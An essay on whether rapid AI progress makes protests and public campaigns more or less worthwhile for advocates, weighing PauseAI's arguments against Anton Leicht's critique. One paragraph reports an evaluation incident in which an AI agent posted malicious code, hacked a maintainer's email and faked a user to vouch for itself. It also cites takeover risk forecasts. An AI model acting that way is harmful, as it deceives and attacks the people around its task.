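# Does rapid AI progress make protests and public campaigns more or less worthwhile?

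## What is being compared, and how public pressure is meant to work

Advocacy groups divide limited money and staff between public pressure (marches, petitions, boycotts, publicity) and quieter work such as lobbying, drafting laws and research. Advocates disagree about how fast progress in artificial intelligence should affect that division. Some think it makes public pressure more urgent, while others think it leaves too little time for a movement to grow. The disagreement matters most to people who want to change how companies and governments develop AI, but it also matters to campaigners on animal welfare, poverty or the climate, whose long-range plans AI may overturn.

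### The next unit of effort

Groups can choose how much to put into protest, so the practical question is about marginal value, meaning what additional money or effort would achieve given what people already spend. An advocate with a spare $100,000 wants to know how much it would add to a public campaign or to lobbying, and whether the expected pace of AI progress changes the comparison.

As an invented example, suppose that with decades to spare, the $100,000 would do 4 units of good through lobbying and 3 through a public campaign. Suppose also that if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is only a few years off, lobbying drops to 1 unit and the campaign to 2. Both tactics have become worse, yet the money should move to the campaign. If the figures had instead dropped to 2 and 1.5, lobbying would still be the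 better choice. So a short timeline (an estimate that transformative AI will arrive within a few years) weakens the case for choosing protest only if it hurts protest more than it hurts the alternative.

The amount already spent on a tactic matters because the best opportunities tend to be taken first. In AI safety, most of the effort so far has gone into quiet work. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a report from the protest research group Social Change Lab that called most AI advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". This neglect is some reason to expect easy wins from public pressure, but protest may only work above a certain size. A march of fifty people may achieve nothing, even if a march of fifty thousand would make the evening news. The next small donation to protest could therefore achieve little, even though the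 tactic is neglected.

The answer also depends on who is asking. For people trying to influence AI, its pace sets their deadline, but it is also part of what they want to change. If they win a slowdown, they also gain time for lobbying and every other tactic. An animal welfare charity has to take the pace of AI as given and ask whether a law that needs fifteen years of campaigning will still matter when it passes. By then, AI might have made meat grown from cells cheap, or it might have made factory farms more profitable. The charity could therefore sensibly respond differently from an AI campaigner who expects the same timeline.

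### Tactics and events

A protest is a public act of objection, such as a march, a picket, a sit-in or a hunger strike. A public campaign is a broader, organised effort to change a decision by mobilising many people through marches, petitions, boycotts, mass contact with legislators or publicity. A corporate campaign is a public campaign in which organisers make a specific demand of one company and increase the pressure until it agrees. Animal welfare groups have used them to get food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

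Activists often distinguish between an inside game and an outside game. The inside game is influence through access and expertise, such as lobbying, advising officials, drafting policy or working within companies. The outside game is public pressure on decision-makers by people who lack direct access to them. In practice, the two overlap. An organiser who brings two hundred constituents to a senator's office and leaves behind a draft bill is doing both. The Humane League, an animal charity with a reputation for careful negotiation with companies, also holds protests.

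Two kinds of incident can change what either game achieves. A trigger event is a widely publicised incident that suddenly makes many people care about an issue, whether or not it caused harm. For AI, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a trigger event. A warning shot is an AI incident that causes or reveals serious danger but falls short of catastrophe. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a possible example that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a November 2026 lecture. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then hacked the email of the person who maintained the code and set up a fake user to vouch for its request. An incident like this can reveal serious danger without most of the public noticing, which would make it a warning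 shot but not a trigger event.

### Five routes from protest to a decision

Protest can work by giving politicians information about voters. A poll may show that most people favour a policy, but answering a poll takes little effort, so a legislator learns little from it about who will remember the issue on election day. People who give up a Saturday or spend an hour on the phone show that they care. In January 2012 Wikipedia and thousands of other websites blacked out their pages for a day to protest against two US anti-piracy bills, and many of them showed visitors how to contact Congress. Several of the bills' supporters changed sides that day, and the Senate postponed its vote two days later. Technology companies had also been lobbying against the bills, so the result can't be attributed to the callers alone.

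Public pressure can also work by drawing attention to a subject, which requires no specific demand. The Occupy Wall Street camps of 2011 never agreed on a list of demands, but American news outlets wrote about income inequality far more often that autumn than they had in the summer. Such attention puts a subject on the agenda without settling what anyone does about it. That is a serious limitation for a cause like AI safety, where the details of a rule matter.

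Protesters can also harm a target directly. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up roughly three-quarters of bus passengers, boycotted the buses for 381 days from December 1955. The bus company lost a large part of its income, although it took a Supreme Court ruling to end segregation on the buses. This approach works only if the target needs something the protesters can withhold. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, had something similar in mind when he told Transformer that a one-day protest does not pressure a company, and that activists have to come back every day and be "actually annoying". But he had no purchases to withhold, so the harm he could do was mostly embarrassment.

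Protests also recruit people. On 1 February 1960, four students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. Their sit-in won almost nothing that week, but within two months sit-ins had spread to dozens of cities. In April, students from those sit-ins founded the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which later organised voter registration across the South.

Finally, a disruptive group can make its moderate allies easier to deal with. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's more extreme groups do to its moderate ones. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, was unpopular and declared its own direct action a failure. But Social Change Lab, according to Transformer's account of its research, credits the blockades with drawing so much attention to insulation that more moderate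 groups gained ground and won policy changes. Cathy Rogers, a consultant who co-wrote the lab's report on AI, warned that extreme groups can also harm moderate ones, especially when people turn violent and make the whole movement look bad.

These routes take very different amounts of time to work. The payoff lag, the time between putting effort into a tactic and seeing its first real effect, was days for the website blackout. It can be years for a protest that mainly recruits new members. "Protest" is therefore too broad a category for anyone worried about deadlines. A group that already has a large membership and a vulnerable target may get results within months, while a group starting from nothing has to recruit first.

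### How fast AI is moving

Much of the recent alarm comes from signs that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share had been 1% in March, as Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the company's research. A second sign is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. From these, Cotra and Denain (2026),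 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. The measure leaves out the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the benefit of two years of ordinary research at once. If that is right, the recent rate is a poor guide to 2027.

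Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback, drew the starkest conclusion, telling an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant AI systems that "call the shots" and that nobody, including the US president, could stop (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. This is one expert's judgement, but Christiano formerly led AI safety at a US government institute, and many people in the field have taken the warning seriously.

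Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They built on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), though a target is not quite a forecast. Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives the latest of these dates, using a model with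 only eight parameters. Kwa published it in February, before the autumn's findings, and might get an earlier date today.

Several writers think people changed their views too much after the autumn's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is weak evidence about whether AI will soon match top experts in everything else. He also doubts the size of the speed-up, which some Anthropic staff put at up to 12 times. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best models instead of an older one, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that those answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with company data on the length of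 tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in real work. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

The sceptics' objections are good, and confidence in a 2027 date would be misplaced, but the sceptics' recent predictions have been less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An advocate planning today should probably consider both the possibility that the decisive period is the next two years and the possibility that it comes in the 2030s. A campaign that gets results within a year is useful in either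 case, but one that needs ten years depends on the decisive period coming later.

### Three views

Some people think fast AI progress makes public pressure more valuable, because expert persuasion alone cannot overcome the companies' incentives in the time left. Others think it makes public pressure less valuable, because movements take years to build and may end up demanding the wrong things. A third group thinks the pace of AI alone doesn't favour either protest or lobbying, and that the next dollar should go to whatever will show results first.

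Much of this disagreement is about facts. Advocates differ over how long public pressure takes to work, and whether a trigger event can achieve in weeks what otherwise takes years of organising. They disagree about what companies and governments have conceded to crowds and what they have conceded to experts. They also disagree about whether a mass movement on AI would keep its original aim and its credibility once millions of people with other grievances joined. Some doubt that strikes and other old sources of leverage will last, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers.

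## The view that fast progress makes public pressure more valuable

Holly Elmore, an animal advocate who later founded PauseAI US, argued for public campaigning on AI in 2023. She said that before ChatGPT, most people treated AI catastrophe as science fiction, so anyone worried about it could only work quietly in research, in government or inside AI companies. In her view, ChatGPT made the subject respectable, but the experts kept to their old methods and did almost no public campaigning. Elmore wants an indefinite worldwide halt to work on the most powerful models until developers can show that continuing is safe.

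Fast progress matters to Elmore's case partly because she wants delay for its own sake, whereas most advocates regard it as a drawback when a rule slows an industry down. She cites an estimate that US federal bodies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental impact assessment, which only has to describe a project's likely effects. Delay is worth more on a short timeline. If transformative AI were five years away, a two-year delay would add 40% to the time left for safety work, but if it were forty years away, the same delay would add only 5%. Public pressure may not be able to produce a delay soon enough, however.

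### Lobbying without voters

People who hold this view argue that AI companies profit from speed and that governments want the investment and the strategic advantage. An expert can persuade an official, but can't offer votes in return or cause trouble if the official does nothing. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In the United States, AI executives and investors back a campaign network called Leading the Future, which has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026).

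Transformer describes experts' early victories as fragile. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 introduced transparency rules for developers, but President Trump rescinded it within fifteen months. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 but has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

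Some legislators have themselves asked for public pressure. PauseAI says that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. An Australian volunteer heard from a politician's staff that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

The claim that expert advocacy is too slow doesn't fit this history very well. Biden signed his order eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, and only a handful of people came. Lobbying was quick, but its results didn't last. Popular victories can be undone too. Elmore lists American Prohibition among the successes of advocacy, but it was repealed after thirteen years.

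Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, replies that one president can undo overnight what another did overnight, while a change in what the public finds acceptable usually survives an election. He is probably right, but durability matters most when policies have to last a long time. If the decisive period ends in five years, a rule that lasts thirteen years works as well as a permanent one. An order that lasts fifteen months ends too soon on almost any timeline, so his argument has some force even for people who expect transformative AI soon, though it has more for those who expect it in the 2040s.

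Legislators may also ask for more public support as a polite way to end a meeting. Governments have sometimes acted without it, and PauseAI's leaders concede that countries agreed to restrict human cloning with no strong constituency behind the idea. They reply that nobody stood to make much money from cloning people, which seems fair. Bricmont's request and the Australian remark are evidence for the value of letters and calls from a legislator's own voters, but neither shows that a march in San Francisco would have the same effect. One Tasmanian volunteer was offered a meeting after sending an MP a single letter, though an MP would presumably be as open to a letter about a danger thirty years away.

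### Turning concern into participation

Supporters also point to polls. In August 2023, 82% of American adults told YouGov and the AI Policy Institute that AI development should go slowly and deliberately. YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause that year, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities got 51% when it repeated the question. Transformer reports that 72% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest British survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. If so many people already agree, organisers can skip persuading them and ask them to act.

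Joseph Miller, who now leads PauseAI UK, argued in 2024 that people will turn against AI when it threatens their jobs, but that they tend to react too late to something that grows exponentially. He sees organising as a way to bring that reaction forward. By this argument, organisers would add little if AI improved slowly, because the public would react in time without them. Elmore adds that people may become less willing to stop once they like using AI and depend on it, even if the danger has become clearer.

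But very few of these worried people have done anything. PauseAI says the largest AI safety protest up to mid-2026 was in London that February, with 300 participants. Transformer reports that a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office the next month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a grant application on Manifund, a funding website, Social Change Lab called this a "mobilization gap" and said that almost no empirical research existed on how to close it. The lab asked for $52,750, partly to test whether warnings about jobs, surveillance, warfare or extinction make people more likely to sign a petition or join a group. So when the lab applied, the claim that organising can turn concern into action at low cost had little evidence behind it. PauseAI went from a handful of protesters to 300 on a tiny budget, but that took almost three years.

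The message may be part of the problem. People rank existential risk last among their worries about AI, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) accepts that the public has to be mobilised, but argues that talking directly about extinction will not build the movement required.

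Alex McCoy and John Sherman respond to this by proposing that campaigns begin with what people already resent. McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that hundreds of people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children or data centres, but not over extinction. He calls these issues the "symptoms" and says the disease is a small set of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mostly about extinction. But he imagines a family in Ohio where the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school and a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT. He wants campaigners to recruit that family through the worries it already has, and says the hard part is persuading people "that they can make a difference".

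This would probably bring in more people than warnings about extinction have, but it would also change the movement's aims. A family that joined to stop a data centre may be satisfied when the company builds it in the next county. The strategy serves Sherman's purposes only if a good share of the newcomers come to care about the larger danger, and the polls can't show whether they would.

### Having a group ready before something happens

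A third argument for acting early is that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist, as Social Change Lab argues in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025). The Chernobyl disaster strengthened an existing anti-nuclear movement, and the murder of George Floyd in 2020 did the same for Black Lives Matter, which was seven years old. Public attention fades after such an event, so a group that starts recruiting only then may be too late. PauseAI concludes that it needs local chapters and trained organisers now.

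There is some evidence that people can't improvise a protest movement. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam compared people who went to Mississippi for Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters, with people who applied and then withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause. Those who went had more friends taking part and more experience of organising, both of which take time to acquire.

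A short timeline makes it worse to delay building a campaign group, which is slightly different from making a group more worth building. Suppose, as an invented example, that a useful trigger event has a 20% chance of occurring in any given year, and that a new group needs two years before it can exploit one. If transformative AI is ten years away, a group that starts today has eight usable years and an 83% chance of at least one such event in that time. Starting a year later only reduces that chance to 79%. If transformative AI is three years away, starting today leaves one usable year and a 20% chance, and starting next year leaves no chance. The group with three years has more reason to start immediately, but it is also much more likely to waste its money. Fast progress might make trigger events more common, and if their likelihood rose to 50% a year, that group's chance would rise to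 50%.

The example suggests that people with short timelines should fund groups that already exist, since these have already spent the two years. PauseAI, for example, has a presence in more than 15 countries. In mid-2026 Fournes said he was at least 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. That could still be too late for anyone who expects 2027 to be decisive. His forecast may also be too optimistic, since he made it while raising money and most people who forecast their own growth are too hopeful.

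Some movements have grown very quickly. Greta Thunberg began protesting alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and by the following March more than a million students were on strike. If a movement can grow that fast, a donor could hold money back until a trigger event occurs. Social Change Lab uses Thunberg as an encouraging example but notes that campaigners and scientists had already spent decades laying the groundwork. The AI movement has had no comparable preparation. The release of ChatGPT fits the lab's argument less well. No protest movement was ready for it, yet governments acted within a year because policy experts were ready, which suggests that preparing for the next trigger event could equally mean drafting legislation in advance.

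### A simple demand in a changing field

*AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, a report from Social Change Lab (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), describes technology outrunning democratic oversight and a civil society response that is small, concentrated in rich countries and divided over whether to focus on present harms or extinction. The researchers think movements may be "particularly well-suited" to AI (quoted in Transformer) because it is fast, unpredictable and wide-ranging. Their reasoning seems to be that expert bodies deal with one known harm at a time, whereas a movement can demand general caution before anyone knows which harm will come first.

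In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy commentator Anton Leicht argues that unpredictability counts against movements, because the right policy depends on details that keep shifting, such as how good Chinese models are and whether developers spend their computing power on training models or on running them. A movement built around halting at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would already have had an unworkable demand by the time he wrote. A crowd that has marched behind a slogan can't change its demand in a week, as a small group of experts can.

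Elmore had answered a similar point two years earlier, arguing that campaigners supply the spirit of a law and leave the letter to legislators and specialists. The demand "Pause AI" contains no number that can go out of date. This is a good answer to Leicht's examples, but someone still has to define a pause, and the companies will lobby that person too. Fast change makes this sort of public pressure more valuable only if trusted experts have a workable text ready when politicians give way. Advocates who moved all their funding from drafting to protests would therefore make the protests less effective.

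### How much money has gone where

Advocates' most common argument to donors is that public campaigning is neglected. Rogers and colleagues estimate that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. This comparison is of limited use because most AI funding goes into building and selling AI, and technical safety research would also be a tiny share of the total.

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions to take the danger of AI seriously, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. PauseAI, which campaigns publicly in more than 15 countries, spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026. Even if "hundreds of millions" means only $200 million, donors spent about a hundred times as much per year on elite persuasion as PauseAI spent in total. Research also has more staff than advocacy. The director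 of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, counted about 203 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

The director's advocates include government relations staff, so the ratio suggests that the field had too few lobbyists and communicators relative to researchers. It doesn't show whether the field had too few protesters. PauseAI is also only one organisation, and ControlAI, a London-based group that also wants to stop superintelligence, has roughly ten times its budget. ControlAI pays for advertising and once flew a blimp over a government summit on AI, but it doesn't organise demonstrations, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Donors have also begun paying for social media videos about AI risk. Publicity aimed at the general public is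 therefore much less neglected than when Elmore wrote, while local organising and street protest still have very little funding.

Donors may have had good reasons to stay away from advocacy. A clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue, which Elmore herself calls the biggest downside of advocacy. She imagines Donald Trump taking up the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. She replies that politicians will fight over AI whatever safety campaigners do, so staying silent would leave industry unopposed. She also expects advocacy to draw on people who could not have done technical research, so it would compete with other work less than its critics fear. Even if volunteers cost little, donors still have to choose between paying an organiser and paying a lobbyist.

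None of this depends on how fast AI is moving, because a neglected tactic with a high marginal value is worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2048. Progress matters only because a booming industry can spend more on political opposition. McCoy told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. On that view, a larger industry makes volunteers and voters more valuable because they are the main resource that safety advocates could have more of than the industry does.

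### What British abolition took

Miller is encouraged by the campaign against the British slave trade, which he told Transformer was "very successful, very quickly, in changing the minds of the public". He added that the trade was deeply embedded in the economy and very costly to end, "and yet they did it anyway". Abolitionists also combined popular campaigning with patient work in Parliament, much as Elmore recommends.

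The campaign's early years support Miller's view. Twelve men founded the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in May 1787. Within a year, Parliament had received about a hundred petitions, and in July 1788 it passed a law limiting how many captives a ship could carry. In 1792 campaigners delivered 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and the House of Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually.

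Then the campaign stalled. The House of Lords delayed the measure, Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, and petitioning by ordinary people began to look like sedition. Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807. Abolitionists had prepared the way a year earlier through insider tactics, winning a ban on supplying captives to foreign colonies by presenting it as a way to help win the war. Parliament didn't pass a law ending slavery in most of the empire until 1833.

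By 1792, five years into their campaign, the abolitionists had mass support, a safety rule for slave ships and a vote in one chamber that led to no ban. Turning that support into law took another fifteen years. AI campaigners already have favourable polls, so winning public support, the part that went quickly for the abolitionists, is what they need least. This history is therefore much more hopeful for someone who expects transformative AI in thirty years than for someone who expects it in five.

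Abolition is also an example people remember because it succeeded. In 1842 the Chartists, who wanted the vote for working men, brought Parliament a petition with more than three million signatures, and the Commons refused to hear them. Modern campaigners can recruit faster than either group could, and they need to persuade only a few companies and governments. But those governments are competing with one another, as Britain and France were when opponents of abolition warned that the French would take over the trade if Britain gave it up. The most useful precedent for campaigners with little time may be the law of 1788, a limited rule that left the slave trade in place but passed only fourteen months after the campaign began.

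## The view that fast progress makes public pressure less valuable

Many opponents of a mass movement on AI also want limited rules like the law of 1788. They think a movement would take too long to build, demand the wrong things and get in the way of experts who are already talking to governments. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, makes the fullest version of this case in a September 2025 essay. He takes the risks of advanced AI seriously but thinks an attempt to create a popular safety movement is "quite likely to do more harm than good".

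### The time a movement needs

Many successful movements took decades. Campaigners for women's rights demanded the vote at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but American women had no constitutional right to it until 1920. Someone who expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 would therefore see little value in a movement that will peak in 2045.

Short timelines also leave lobbyists with less time. If transformative AI is three years away instead of ten, a lobbyist who can start work tomorrow loses 70% of her useful years, while a new group that needs two years to recruit loses almost 90%. But a group that has already finished recruiting loses 70% too, and a lobbyist who needs four years to get to know the right officials has no useful years left.

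Election dates matter too. In the August 2026 ChinaTalk interview *how ai becomes a political crisis*, Leicht predicted that many American politicians would avoid AI until after the November midterms, then feel obliged to pass some legislation on it in the next Congress. If he is right, organisations that already have members can take part in those decisions, while those that start recruiting in 2027 may miss most of them.

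### Demands that go out of date

Leicht's central argument is that a movement can split over whether to change its specific demand. People join because of a general idea and that demand, and they judge their leaders by progress on it, so leaders who change it can look like traitors.

That makes an outdated demand, such as a pause at the level of GPT-4, hard to drop. The training limit in Leicht's other example was about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers have since found that models give better answers if they compute for longer when answering. This extra computation doesn't count towards the training total, so the amount of training computation became a poor guide to what a model could do.

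He contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints behind one demand that never changed. He says that coalition did not transfer easily to other issues, and the UK Independence Party did badly after the referendum. He may be underestimating how well the coalition lasted, since Nigel Farage later took many of the same voters into a new party, Reform UK, which won about 14% of the vote in 2024. In any case, safety advocates have mostly asked for things like transparency rules and whistleblower protection, and Leicht doubts that anyone will march for those.

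This argument depends more on the pace of AI than his others do. If the right policy stayed the same for twenty years, a movement's rigidity would do it little harm. But a short timeline also means that a demand has to change fewer times. Someone who expects the decisive period to end in three years needs a demand that will stay suitable for three years, and a demand to freeze AI at whatever level it has reached when the law takes effect could easily do so.

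A freeze still has to cover the right activity. Leicht points out that legislators could stop companies from releasing new models while leaving them free to build stronger ones and use them internally. Thieves could still steal those models, or the company could lose control of them. So a simple demand can stay popular for years even though the obvious way of meeting it leaves much of the danger in place.

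Experts also back rules that go out of date. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in Leicht's example. Leicht's *A Moving Target* (2025) describes how EU legislators first regulated finished applications, added rules for general-purpose models at the last minute when those models became important, and then saw developers change methods again. He thinks the training threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had the same problem. He also admits that if the US government asked him for an ideal AI policy, he could not give a very strong answer.

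The experts' remaining advantage is that they can fix a rule without first persuading thousands of supporters, as EU officials did when they adjusted the details through a code of practice. But officials could do the same with a law that a movement had won, if campaigners left the details to them, as Elmore recommends.

### Progress that nobody can see

A movement can change its demands if its members agree on what they are trying to reduce. Leicht gives the example of road safety, where campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone measured success by the number of deaths. Nobody can measure the risk of human extinction in the same way, so a leader who wants to drop an old demand has no figure to show the members. Some apparent victories could also increase the danger, for example if companies stopped selling their strongest models but kept using them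 internally.

Supporters of a movement that wants "safety" can't see the risk fall, and expert groups have the same problem with their donors. Campaigners for a slowdown are in a somewhat better position because they can follow the speed of progress. They could try to bring down Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, and METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic. Both estimates are rough and rely on Anthropic's own evidence, and a lower number would not prove that the models had become safer.

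### Allies with other priorities

Movement capture happens when a movement's members or allies replace its original aim with others they care about more. Leicht expects this to happen to AI safety if organisers recruit people through other worries, such as jobs or the environment, which is close to what McCoy and Sherman propose. On this view, when safety leaders can't offer a clear next step, advocates for these other causes will.

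In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Leicht applies this argument to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction. He predicts that if such a bill came close to passing, legislators would bargain over the details, and the groups with the biggest constituencies would get what they wanted. Safety advocates might win a halt to construction but lose the limits on what companies develop internally. The Transformer article *AI populism's safety problem* likewise calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and notes that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective".

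A supporter of a pause replied to Leicht in *contra leicht on ai pauses* that a group strong enough to make a pause popular would probably have some say in its terms. The supporter also wrote that a movement against AI was already forming "whether he likes it or not", so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. In the comments, Leicht agreed that the movement would happen either way, but he thought safety advocates could steer it only slightly and would tie their concerns to policies that did not address them.

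The two differ mainly on how precise a policy has to be. The critic says some safety advocates would welcome any slowdown from a ban on data centres, even without the rest of the policy. Leicht thinks an incomplete version could be worse than nothing. If he is right, it is dangerous for safety advocates to be junior partners in a coalition, because the senior partners have no reason to insist on the parts that matter for safety. People who think any delay is valuable can be less particular about their allies.

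### Manufactured support and blame

Leicht also worries that organisers will spoil support that already exists. In his example, a politician cares about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what millions of other people think, rather than for their votes. If her opponents can show that donors recruited and placed those activists, she may ignore them, along with people who called her office unprompted. Critics would call all of it astroturfing, meaning a funded, organised effort presented as spontaneous public feeling.

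He thinks apparently genuine anger on the populist right helped persuade the Senate to reject a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and that this anger would have carried less weight if safety groups had spent the previous year organising it. He adds that Trump administration officials were already watching who funded AI safety groups. But politicians don't usually assume that trade union members have no opinions of their own just because unions employ organisers. An accusation of manufactured support would do most damage to a group that hid its funding or wrote its supporters' letters for them. Groups could answer it well by publishing their donors and bringing real constituents to meetings.

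Activists could also damage the reputation of expert advocates. Most people know little about AI safety, so the activists they see on television may shape what they think of everyone in the field. Opponents would then use the activists' mistakes against policy groups, especially if the same donors funded both. Violence would make this easier. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) reports that an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note opposing such projects.

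Radical groups can help moderate ones, as Leicht accepts, but only if people can tell them apart and some moderates want a milder version of what the radicals want. In March 2026 he saw no such moderates in Congress. Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data centre bill within hours and offered no milder version. Outside Congress, however, a milder position appeared that June and July, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said publicly that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. Nobody has shown that protesters caused this, and a better explanation may be that the employees and executives had seen AI accelerate their own research.

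### Smaller groups with their own members

Leicht's alternative still involves public pressure. He wants several narrow organisations, each speaking for people with a definite stake in AI, such as workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by backing legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He thinks other groups are less likely to take over an organisation like this because its purpose is specific. He also thinks the public is less likely to blame AI safety researchers for its mistakes.

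The plan suits short timelines in one respect, because these groups can work with constituencies that already exist. But those constituencies have their own aims. An artists' group may help pass a transparency law and then lose interest once its members have a payment scheme for the use of their work. Safety advocates would need a new ally for each bill. Some of the most serious dangers, such as losing control of a model inside a company, also have no obvious constituency.

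Narrow groups also face suspicion about their funding. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and asked about Encode's connections to him. Leicht's model probably reduces the risks of capture and blame, but it can't remove them. It also leaves the least popular part of the safety agenda without public backing.

### Competition between companies and countries

Protesters usually need a target that can give them what they want. No single AI company can stop AI development, because its rivals can carry on. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer refuses to join a slowdown.

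Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though its smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If they are right, a campaign that spent a year winning the same delay from one company would have gained very little time.

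Leicht argues that if only the United States paused, money, chips and researchers would eventually move elsewhere, and AI might return under governments that citizens can't influence. A treaty would have to include nearly every country, since a single one that stayed out could attract the whole industry. To prevent this, the Sanders bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws, but Leicht says the ban would do nothing about chips already abroad or suppliers who relocate.

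He also thinks a pause agreed with China would favour China. In the ChinaTalk interview he said the United States would be giving up progress in the field where it leads, while China could use the time to build its own chip industry. To make the bargain fair, inspectors would have to check much of China's industrial policy, which he considers extremely difficult. Fast progress strengthens this objection because, if AI systems help to build better ones, a lead of a few months could soon become much larger, and the leading country will be less willing to give it up.

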